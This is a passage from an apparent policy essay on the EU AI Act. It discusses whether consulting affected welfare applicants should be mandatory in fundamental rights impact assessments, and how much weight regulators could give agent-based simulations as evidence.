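Researchers could also measure how much local variation there is to accommodate by asking applicants and officials in several member states to judge the same fictional cases. If they mostly agreed, a more detailed European standard would be easier to defend. If they disagreed as much within countries as between them, national standards would have the same problem as a European one. But part of the dispute is about whether agreement makes a rule fair, which is a philosophical question that no experiment can settle.

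### Should participation be compulsory?

The European Parliament introduced the fundamental rights impact assessment in its 2023 amendments to the draft Act. Its version would have required deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. The final law reduced this to a suggestion in the preamble.

Ahrweiler calls stakeholder engagement "a prerequisite, not an add-on", which suggests it should be mandatory. Voluntary participation depends on the goodwill of the agency whose decisions people may want to challenge, and applicants for benefits have little power to insist on being consulted. But a duty to consult could produce the participation washing she warns about. It would also cost money and delay useful systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) already considers the Act's demands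 on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real".

A member state might try to introduce the duty on its own. The Act expressly allows national laws that protect workers better, but it has no similar clause for welfare applicants. A rule about how a country's own agencies adopt software would probably be easier to defend than one about what companies may sell.

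Researchers could settle much of this by comparing agencies that consult applicants before fixing the criteria with similar agencies that carry out only the standard assessment. They would measure how often the criteria changed, how many decisions applicants successfully appealed, and what the process cost. The AI Office could help by asking in its template whom the agency consulted and what it changed as a result. If consultation rarely changed anything even when officials had to respond to it, the case for a general duty to consult would be weak.

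### Could a simulation count as evidence?

An agency could probably use a simulation in an impact assessment, because the Act lists what the agency must describe but does not prescribe a method for identifying risks. The agency could run its current and proposed rules on a simulated population and report which groups would lose support. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system's release, except tests in real-world conditions, so building such a model would not in itself trigger the high-risk duties.

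Ahrweiler calls her models "policy sandboxes", but a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act is a trial of an AI system under a plan agreed with a public authority. A simulation of a welfare office does not qualify by itself, but it could form part of the plan, for instance by supplying artificial applicants on whom the provider tests the system before any real person depends on it. When the trial ends, the authority writes a report that the provider can use to help show compliance.

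Regulators would have to decide how much weight to give the results. Ahrweiler acknowledges that AI FORA's models simplified the institutions they represented, often relied on poor data and mostly covered short periods, and she concludes that their power to prescribe policy "remains limited". Such a model can reveal a danger that officials had overlooked, which the agency should then investigate. But a model may show no harm to single mothers only because its designers left out whatever causes the harm.

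Regulators could test a model's reliability on a reform that has already happened. The modellers would use only data from before the reform to predict which groups would gain or lose support. The regulator would then compare the predictions with the agency's records. A model that passed several such tests would deserve some weight as evidence that a similar new rule is safe. Until then, regulators should treat its results as a list of risks to check.
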